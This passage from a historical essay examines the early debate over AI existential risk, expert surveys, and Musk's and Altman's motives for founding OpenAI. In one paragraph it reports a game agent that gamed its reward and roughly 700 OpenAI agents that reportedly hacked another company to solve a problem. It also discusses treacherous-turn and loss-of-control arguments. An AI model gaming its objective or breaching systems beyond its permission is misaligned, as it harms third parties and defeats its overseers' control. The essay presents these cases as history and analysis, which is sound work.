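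A third reader argued that publishing could slow a race, because a laboratory that knows how far its rivals have got can stop to think, rather than having to guess and hurry. The reader compared this to the arms treaties between America and Russia, which rely on each side inspecting the other. But as the first commenter replied, laboratories could show each other their work privately without publishing it.

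LessWrong readers were already debating in 2020 whether OpenAI's work was increasing the risk to humanity's survival. A former employee of Yudkowsky's institute answered that it depended on the alternative, since much of the same work would continue if OpenAI closed and its researchers took jobs at Google. Others replied that a company with capped investor returns was less likely to misuse AGI than an ordinary one, though OpenAI has since removed the cap.

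Another reply addressed the fear of a sudden jump. Anyone with enough money could have built bigger versions of existing models, so if nobody had done so until much later, AI might have leapt ahead when somebody finally did. By building them early, OpenAI let people see AI's progress in smaller steps. This is a serious answer to Alexander, because smaller steps give researchers more chances to notice problems. But the steps also come sooner, and how much sooner is a separate question.

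*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) disagrees with Yudkowsky and says OpenAI has, on balance, helped reduce the risk from AI, mainly because its products were useful enough to interest people and made enough mistakes to worry them. ChatGPT gave people a real system to argue about, when most had been able to discuss AI risk only in the abstract. But in Mallaby's account, ChatGPT's release also ended the laboratories' reasons for moving gradually.

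## The machine learning researchers' case that the warnings were mistaken, 2015–2017

OpenAI's founders and most of their critics believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but many machine learning researchers did not. These researchers worked on the systems that had persuaded Altman the danger was getting closer, and they thought the people raising the alarm overestimated what those systems could do.

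### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known objection in 2015. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion about "unfriendly AI" (UFAI), quotes him comparing work on evil machines to work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng said Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, but people have to get there first. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and said, "I don't know how to productively work on that."

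Ng claimed both that the danger was far off and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. The second claim is harder to answer. Someone trying to prevent mid-air collisions in 1850 would have had no aeroplanes to study, and might have spent years on balloons. Musk's grants give Ng some support, since few of the 37 projects they funded concerned deep learning.

His claim about timing was weaker. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom had never said superintelligence was close. He had argued that people should start early because the problem of control might take a long time to solve. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear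 chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

Dafoe and Russell chose an example in which the sceptic was wrong, but enthusiasts have often been wrong about AI. LeCun complained in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). Experts could also underestimate progress. Metz reports that two weeks before DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo in January 2016, LeCun said a machine that could beat a professional Go player was unlikely. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion by five games to none. If LeCun could misjudge what a rival laboratory had already built, researchers might get much less warning of a dangerous system than Ng's comparison implies.

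### The wish to dominate

LeCun also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. People compete for dominance because they evolved as social animals, and a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. Other researchers thought the public was confused about this. In a 2016 survey by the project AI Impacts, 74 researchers described what they thought people most misunderstood about AI. Eleven named the belief that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and five named the belief that it would go outside its programming.

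This is a good answer to films about robot uprisings, but Bostrom's argument did not rely on a desire for power. His hypothetical machine for calculating pi gathers computers because they help it calculate. Dafoe and Russell made the same point, writing that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They said it came from giving an objective to a system more intelligent than the people who set that objective, because the system's actions might be unpredictable and irreversible.

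Two examples from OpenAI did not require an AI system to have any wish to dominate anyone. In the harmless one, OpenAI trained a system to win points in a boat-racing video game, and according to Metz, it did so by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

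LeCun's argument still has some force, because engineers choose what they train a system to do and can try to train it to respect limits. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can do this reliably for systems much more capable than themselves, and the example of the boat in a video game cannot settle that question.

### Claims nobody could test

In March 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks debated the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris at a Palm Springs conference organised by Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos. Harris warned that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied. Metz, who had a recording, took him to mean that the claim was unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong.

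Brooks had a point, because someone who predicts a catastrophe without giving a date can never be shown to be wrong. Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn makes the prediction even harder to test, since it discounts an AI's good behaviour as evidence of safety. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar objection in 2026. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

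But Ng's "hundreds of years" was no easier to test. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so both sides have to rely on narrower, testable claims about, for example, whether systems find unintended ways to score well and whether AI is speeding up AI research.

Researchers have begun to measure the second of these, though outsiders cannot yet check the results. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a research non-profit that sent four people to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors.

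### What alarm might cost

Zuckerberg already thought Musk was being an alarmist when he hosted him for dinner in November 2014. Neither man would discuss the evening in detail with Metz, so the account comes mainly from LeCun, who sided with Zuckerberg.

The argument became public in July 2017. In a live Facebook video, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible". He said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he worried that panic could threaten benefits such as self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

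Zuckerberg's concern about delaying AI deserves a serious answer. If self-driving cars would halve the roughly 1.2 million road deaths a year, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths, and those deaths would be certain, unlike an AI catastrophe. LeCun feared another loss of research funding. Governments and companies had cut their budgets when AI failed to live up to earlier excitement, and frightening stories about superintelligence could raise expectations just as much as hopeful ones.

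Others made the same case with ridicule. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opposing technological progress, to people who warned of an AI apocalypse. The recipients included Musk, who had helped launch OpenAI a month earlier.

Dafoe and Russell replied that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. This is a good defence of safety research, which need not delay anything, but a weaker one of the regulation that Musk and Altman wanted, which could have delayed some useful products. Neither caused much delay in those years. Governments did little to restrict AI, and investment grew enormously, including at Zuckerberg's company.

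### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke from the audience after the Palm Springs debate. He said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. People who build AI systems know where the systems fail, while outsiders may see only the impressive demonstrations.

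Etzioni had tried to show this with data. In March 2016 the main American scholarly society for AI sent its 193 fellows a single anonymous question on his behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

- In the next 10 years: none
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%, or 6 people
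- In more than 25 years: 67.5%, or 54 people
- Never: 25%, or 20 people

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had in effect counted him among those who saw no danger. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that he could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. That slightly overstates the result, because the four options left no room for someone who thought superintelligence possible but not certain.

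Dafoe and Russell also defended the survey that Etzioni was attacking. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked researchers when human-level AI would arrive and what effects it would have. Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that its effect would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 people on that list had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

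Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow in his article who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email. He said that all three of them wanted to judge the risk by data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He did not answer the criticism that his headline was about danger although his question was about dates.

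Etzioni was right, however, to be suspicious of Müller and Bostrom's dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) notes that 72 of their 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI. People there were more likely to reply than other researchers and typically expected human-level AI sooner. A more recent case shows how much results can depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on AI existential risk put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at about 50% before the talks began. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

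### What the larger surveys found

Two later surveys avoided the problem by contacting people who had published at major conferences, most of whom did not specialise in AGI. The table compares the dates respondents gave with the earlier results.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | When it would have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people, 72 of them from an AGI conference | Machines can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
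| Etzioni, March 2016 | 80 fellows | Superintelligence | Not asked; 92.5% said after 25 years or never |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Walsh, early 2017 | 301 experts in AI and robotics | As for Müller and Bostrom | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |

Walsh also surveyed readers of a news website, who gave 2039, almost the same date as Müller and Bostrom's respondents. His experts gave a date more than 20 years later, so much of the field shared the sceptics' view on timing. But Ng's "hundreds of years" was much longer than most researchers expected.

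AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is the best evidence of how dangerous researchers thought AI was. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. About two-thirds thought the problem Russell described was at least moderately important. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and only 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority. But respondents doubted that there would be a sudden intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 50% chance within thirty years.

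AI Impacts was not neutral, since Musk's grant program had paid for some of its work and Dafoe helped with the survey. Small changes in wording also had a large effect on the answers. Researchers said about 40 years when asked when machines would do every task, but 90 years when asked about every occupation, which makes little sense because an occupation is made up of tasks. The survey can show that a substantial share of the field took the danger seriously, but it is a poor guide to the exact probability.

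The results support Musk's grants more than the founding of OpenAI. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 45 years could sensibly want others to start work on controlling it. But the same estimate made it less urgent to build a rival to Google in 2015, because there would have been decades to see whether Google could be trusted.

### Researchers who were worried

There was evidence before these surveys that the field was divided. In May 2015 Scott Alexander published a list of respected AI researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or the risks it posed. The ten living researchers on the list included Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. Alexander also listed two pioneers of computing, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had expected machines to overtake human intelligence.

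The list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried, but it doesn't show how common the worry was, because Alexander picked the names with help from people at FLI and Yudkowsky's institute. Not everyone on it was alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

Alexander's better point was that the sceptics journalists quoted were often less sceptical than they sounded. LeCun had called the subject so remote that "we can write science fiction about it". But when asked to clarify, he said that researchers should think about the danger and design precautions even if it was very unlikely, though they had "quite a bit of time". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft appeared under headlines saying there was nothing to fear, but he thought even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified work on them. Alexander concluded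 on Slate Star Codex that both camps wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem without anyone panicking.

That understates the disagreement. Alexander admitted that people differed seriously about whether to expect a hard takeoff, which affected how many researchers were needed and how soon.

### Billionaires as messengers

Because Musk and other famous people were involved, journalists could easily present the dispute as rich amateurs against experts. *Popular Science* ran a piece titled "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". Another outlet described Ng's reaction to people like Musk or Hawking: "you can practically hear him facepalming".

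They did not create the disagreement, though. Alexander recalled that in 2007 people typically dismissed AI risk as a worry of internet crackpots. LeCun was complaining about hype in 2013, before Musk had said anything well known on the subject, and Etzioni's 2016 article criticized Bostrom.

Musk changed how many people heard the argument and which version they heard. Without his tweets and interviews, Zuckerberg would have had no reason to invite him to dinner, and fewer reporters would have asked Ng about evil machines. His talk of demons also gave researchers an easier target than Russell's careful statements, and some academics probably heard only Musk's version and rejected it. But whatever irritation he caused did not turn the field against safety research, since nearly half the respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey wanted more of it.

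The two camps also kept talking. LeCun and Etzioni went to FLI's Asilomar conference in January 2017, along with Musk, Bostrom and Hassabis. Hassabis told Metz in 2018 that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He thought researchers should prepare while things were calm.

### Who has changed position

Hinton was among the fellows who answered Etzioni in 2016, according to Walsh, so he must have thought superintelligence was at least ten years away. In September 2026 he said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he warned that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

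Bengio's view has changed more. People counted him among the sceptics in 2015, and LeCun cited him for the view that there was plenty of time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that by 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. He has since explained that researchers used to expect advanced AI in decades or centuries, and that it may now be only a few years away. His earlier lack of concern depended on having time, so faster progress was a good reason to change his mind.

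LeCun's view never depended only on timing, and he has not changed it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as effectively zero. The same survey found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, so some of them may be rejecting an argument they have never seen in full. LeCun can't be one of them, because he has been debating it since at least 2014. Others object on practical grounds. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that designing a lethal virus is very different from getting one to work.

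Etzioni's claim that AI scientists were not the ones worrying is no longer true. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement doesn't mention extinction, and its signatories asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

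AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
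| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The last column combines two similar questions. The 2016 and 2022 figures are for an "extremely bad" outcome, while the later ones are for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The rise to 10% between 2023 and 2024 is therefore based on comparable figures, but the earlier figures are only roughly comparable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by noting that in 2023 every version of the question produced a median of 5% or 10%.

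Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round of the survey, says that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and people at the leading companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less. Wording still affected the answers too, since the date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task.

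A smaller and newer poll suggests that many researchers still share part of the sceptics' view. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, consistent with the fellows' 2016 prediction that it would not arrive within ten years. Just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. But 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

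## Did fear of AI cause OpenAI, or would a rival to DeepMind have appeared anyway?

Musk and Altman may have founded OpenAI mainly out of rivalry or ambition, not fear of AI. Even if fear did move them, someone else might soon have started a similar laboratory anyway. People who credit or blame the technologists' public concern about AI risk for OpenAI assume that neither is true.

### The quarrel with Page

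In April 2026 Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk placed the remark in a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, describe the same insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that people would one day merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk answered that humanity would then be doomed, and he later called the insult "the last straw".

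The date of the party is a problem for Musk's explanation. Altman proposed the laboratory in May, and Musk agreed to his outline on 24 June, before the party. The remark may have made Musk more committed, since he did not promise to cover the funding until November, but it can't have been why he first agreed.

Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which makes it easier to see as a cause. According to Fortune's summary of Isaacson's biography, Musk soon afterwards urged Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google, saying "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

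Musk and Page probably had this argument many times. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he used to stay at Page's house and talk to him about AI safety late at night, and said those conversations were the reason OpenAI exists. He said this more than a year before he filed his lawsuit in August 2024, so he did not invent the connection for the trial, though he simplified it for the jury by citing one insult instead of years of disagreement.

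Accounts also differ on what ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the 2015 party. Musk told Isaacson that Page cut him off for recruiting Sutskever from Google. If so, the break was a result of OpenAI's founding rather than a cause.

### The bid for DeepMind

Musk had already tried to buy a leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, in early 2014, but Hassabis chose Google. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, his main reason was that Google credibly promised enough computing power. It looked doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel's support. The reviewer found conflicting accounts of whether Musk or Google had offered DeepMind more independence.

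In Mallaby's judgment, Musk was still bitter a year later and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't build it himself. Musk also took to calling Hassabis an evil genius, on the grounds that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

The lost bid helps to explain why Musk worried so much more about DeepMind than about Facebook or Baidu. In a February 2016 email to Brockman, now in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He was answering a question about salaries, and he concluded that OpenAI should offer researchers more. His complaint was that DeepMind might win, whereas someone who mainly feared an accident might have asked what DeepMind was doing to prevent one.

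Musk had made a profit on his DeepMind shares, so if he had thought of AI as an ordinary business, he would have had little reason to stay angry for years. He was angry because he thought that whoever controlled DeepMind might control humanity's future. His quarrel with Page was about human extinction, and he distrusted Hassabis because of what Hassabis might do with AGI. So most of the rival explanations for OpenAI also depend on fear of AI. Ambition is the exception, since someone can want to build AGI without being afraid of it.

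### Fear or ambition

Musk's donations and what he asked for in return are better evidence of his motives than his statements. In 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research and let reviewers choose the projects. Between December 2015 and May 2017 he gave OpenAI about $38 million (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). OpenAI was then a charity with no shares to give him, so he would have spent the money differently if he had mainly wanted to own the technology.

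By late 2017 Musk was asking for much more. Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk once demanded 90% of a for-profit OpenAI and never stopped asking for a majority. Musk agreed he had at first wanted a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but said new shareholders would have diluted his control as OpenAI grew.

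Brockman gave the jury a more damaging account. AFP's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* reports him saying that Musk, on leaving OpenAI in February 2018, told staff he would develop AI at Tesla without regard for safety. Brockman recalled Musk reasoning that there was no purpose in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Musk now runs a for-profit AI company, xAI. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge, before the jury came in, remarked that "despite these risks" Musk was building a company in "the exact same space".

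OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's safety concerns grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios. That fits 2017 better than 2015, when Musk accepted a plan that would have made him one of five people governing the laboratory. Wanting control also doesn't prove that he wasn't afraid, because fear would lead someone to want control if he believed AI could end humanity and trusted his own judgment above everyone else's.

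Ambition is a weaker explanation for the others, at least if it means a wish to get rich. Musk's lawyer emphasized an August 2017 entry in Brockman's private journal, in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters reports that his stake in OpenAI is now worth close to $30 billion. But he wrote the entry 20 months after the launch, and nobody in 2015 could have expected such a fortune from a charity. The founders may well have wanted to be the people who built AGI, though Altman's blog posts from early 2015 show that he also feared it. No document can show how much each motive mattered.

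### Testimony and emails

Both sides had reasons to shape their stories for the jury. Musk needed to show that he had given money for the public good, and OpenAI that he had wanted control. In AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Testifies in High-stakes Court Bout with Elon Musk*, Altman says part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI. He gave the same reason for refusing Musk's terms in 2017. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)).

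Such claims can be checked against emails, as with the recruitment of Sutskever. Musk testified that he had played a central part in it. Brockman said that he had obtained the final yes in a last-minute text message, after Sutskever had repeatedly committed and then wavered. The emails fit Brockman's version of the last step. On launch day Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. Musk may still have done a lot to persuade Sutskever earlier.

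Emails can mislead too, because people write them to get something. When Altman told Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first, he was appealing to a man who had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind. Altman's blog posts are better evidence of what he thought. Press reports can also misattribute what emails say. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributes to Musk a line about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but Sutskever and Brockman wrote it in a September 2017 email to Musk.

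Where emails and testimony conflict about dates or about who did what, the emails are more reliable. Musk's "mental stress" email is also better evidence of his motive than anything he told the jury, because he wrote it privately to a colleague, citing that stress as a reason to spend more money. In April 2016 he also drafted a reply for a New York Times columnist, saying that he and the others had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI. He wrote that reply for publication, but eight years before the lawsuit.

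These emails and Altman's blog posts make it very likely that fear motivated both men in 2015. They most feared that Google would control AGI.

### Whether the founders could have found other money

Musk gave little more than a quarter of the non-profit's total donations. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom, noted that Brockman objected when Musk's lawyer said Musk's money had been key to the founding.

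But Musk gave early, when OpenAI had few other sources of money. In November 2017 he complained that he was providing 70% of the cash. If that was right, his $38 million implies total donations of about $54 million by then, with only $16 million from everyone else. Brockman put OpenAI's spending on computing in 2017 alone at $30 million. Without Musk, OpenAI would have had to be much smaller for its first two years or find other donors quickly.

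Other donors might have given more if Musk hadn't promised to cover whatever they didn't give. Altman already had three more billionaires on his list of proposed governors. In September 2016 Microsoft also offered OpenAI $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million, and it soon dropped a demand that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products.

Staying competitive was also still fairly cheap. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000. He estimated this would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them over the next year. Several wealthy donors could have paid for that between them.

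But many of the likely donors were worried about AI too. Open Philanthropy, for instance, had made AI risk a priority before it gave OpenAI any money. Other worried donors could have replaced Musk, but that doesn't show that OpenAI could have done without donors who feared AI.

Fear of AI also helped OpenAI recruit researchers. On launch day, Altman told Musk that the new researchers were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. At the trial, Brockman said the non-profit mission had given OpenAI "moral high ground" over competitors such as DeepMind, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. A laboratory that did not claim to protect humanity would have had to attract researchers from Google with money or shares.

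Musk was easier to replace in the daily work. Brockman said that Altman was around much more often than Musk in the early days (Lopatto and Field, 2026). When Musk left in 2018, some staff feared it would be harder to raise money, but Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year.

Altman could probably have started a smaller laboratory without Musk, but it is less clear that he would have. He testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

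### Other possible rivals

Musk exaggerated when he told the jury that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" for AI at the time he helped to start OpenAI. In the 2012 auction for Hinton and his students, Baidu bid as high as $43 million before Google won. Microsoft dropped out after the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and then dropped out again.

Facebook, which had also tried to buy DeepMind, was the strongest competitor. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000.

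DeepMind would have had well-funded competitors in AI research even without OpenAI. But unlike DeepMind, these companies were not committed to building AGI. Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because he thought Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Intel declined to buy 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion in 2017 because it did not expect AI to pay off soon. Even after Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Bill Gates doubted that large language models could work. He said he would remain sceptical until one passed an advanced biology test, which GPT-4 did in front of him in August 2022.

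A start-up such as Vicarious, which Musk had also backed, might have become DeepMind's rival instead. Mallaby's reviewer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic prove that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Anthropic is weak evidence for this, because its founders came from OpenAI and had already built GPT-3 there. Investors might have given much less money to a team that had never done anything similar.

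### Was a race inevitable?

The people who spread the fear of AI may have helped create OpenAI without being necessary to it. AI was going to become valuable whatever anyone thought of its dangers, and in a market economy a valuable technology seldom stays with one company. The founders of a later rival would probably also have claimed to be acting for humanity, because most people think well of themselves, and "stopping a monopoly" is a good reason to compete with Google even for someone who has never read Bostrom. On this argument, the fear affected when a rival appeared and what kind of organisation it was, but one would have appeared anyway.

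A passage in Mallaby's book leans the same way, claiming that competition between America and China made it almost impossible to stop the race among American companies. The reviewer isn't sure whether this was Mallaby's view or Hassabis's, and objects that much of the book describes Altman and Musk starting a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

The emails support the reviewer. The published messages from 2015 never mention China. It came up in July 2017, a year and a half after OpenAI was founded, when Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about Beijing's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

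The reviewer's other objection, that hostile countries have limited nuclear weapons, is less convincing here. Five countries already had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, but it came much too late to prevent a second one.

A bigger problem with the argument for inevitability is that it gives no date. It would hold whether a rival appeared in 2016 or 2030, but those 14 years could have mattered enormously to people trying to work out how to control AI. The existence of companies such as Anthropic and xAI also doesn't show that a race was bound to happen without OpenAI, because both grew out of it.

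### Three counterfactuals

DeepMind got its first major investment through an introduction from Yudkowsky, so if nobody had ever feared AI, DeepMind might not have existed either. In all three cases below, DeepMind exists and Google buys it in 2014.

If Musk, Altman and the other technologists had never come to fear AI, Musk would have had little reason to give $38 million to a laboratory in which he had no stake, and OpenAI would almost certainly not have started as a non-profit in December 2015. Google would still have competed with Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu in AI. A company dedicated to AGI would probably have appeared within a decade or so, especially after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 showed investors what deep learning could do. That company would more likely have been an ordinary business from the start.

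If Musk and his co-founders had been just as worried about AI but had never founded OpenAI, Musk would probably have backed another rival to DeepMind. He had already invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it, and he later founded xAI. Field and Lopatto (2026) report that Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, once listed possible plans for AI, several of them involving Tesla. One was to "find a way to get Demis". Little that Musk did after 2013 suggests he would have been content just to fund safety research. He would probably have controlled a rival he started alone, and he might have found it harder to attract researchers without Altman, Brockman and the promise of a non-profit.

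If the founders had waited until December 2017, they would have needed far more computing power from the start, and OpenAI's disappointing fundraising in 2018 suggests that a charity would have struggled to pay for it. They would probably have had to start a company, and Intel's refusal suggests that some investors would have turned them down. AlphaGo would have made other investors more willing to invest, but it would also have encouraged competitors. Still, the emails and testimony contain no mention of another group that was about to start a comparable laboratory in 2015 or 2016. DeepMind would probably have had no close rival trying to build AGI during those two years.

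## Would one leading laboratory have been safer?

Google owned DeepMind, so Hassabis could have used a lead over other laboratories to be careful only if Google let him. People who regret OpenAI's founding suppose that DeepMind would have been careful if it had no close rival, but OpenAI's defenders doubt that Google would have allowed it. The best evidence is how Google responded between 2014 and 2021, when DeepMind's founders repeatedly asked it to accept limits on its control of DeepMind.

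### The terms of the sale

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee AGI. Google could honour the ban by turning down contracts. The board was a bigger request, because Google was agreeing to give up some control over a technology that nobody had built and whose value nobody could estimate.

Such a promise may be much harder to keep than to make. DeepMind had no important product in 2014, so a board that could say no to Google would have cost the company little. If DeepMind ever built AGI, the laboratory might be worth more than the rest of Google, and the same board could cost shareholders a fortune. Facebook refused the conditions even in 2014, perhaps because it took them more seriously than Google did.

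The founders also lost most of their bargaining power when they sold DeepMind to Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes Google as "a parent company that prints cash", something OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. Hassabis disliked raising money, and he had chosen Google mainly for its computing power. As DeepMind came to depend more on Google's money and computing power, it became less able to threaten to leave.

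### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, almost 19 months after Google announced the purchase. According to Metz and colleagues, it met in a conference room just outside Musk's office. Page attended, about a month after his quarrel with Musk, as did Reid Hoffman, who would soon help to fund OpenAI.

This was an odd group to provide independent oversight, because Page ran the company the board was meant to restrain and Musk had already agreed to help start a rival.

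The board never provided working oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, published a short list of the laboratory's attempts at governance, which *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reproduces. According to his entry for 2015, the board had "one informal meeting" and was then "effectively abandoned".

If Hassabis was right that Musk and Hoffman used what they heard at the meeting to back a competitor, DeepMind had good reason to be wary of briefing outsiders again. The people best able to stand up to Google were rich, well connected and knowledgeable about AI, so they could also start or fund a rival. DeepMind could have avoided this problem by choosing people such as retired judges or academics with no money in technology, but they would have found it harder to tell when the laboratory was taking a risk.

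### Project Mario

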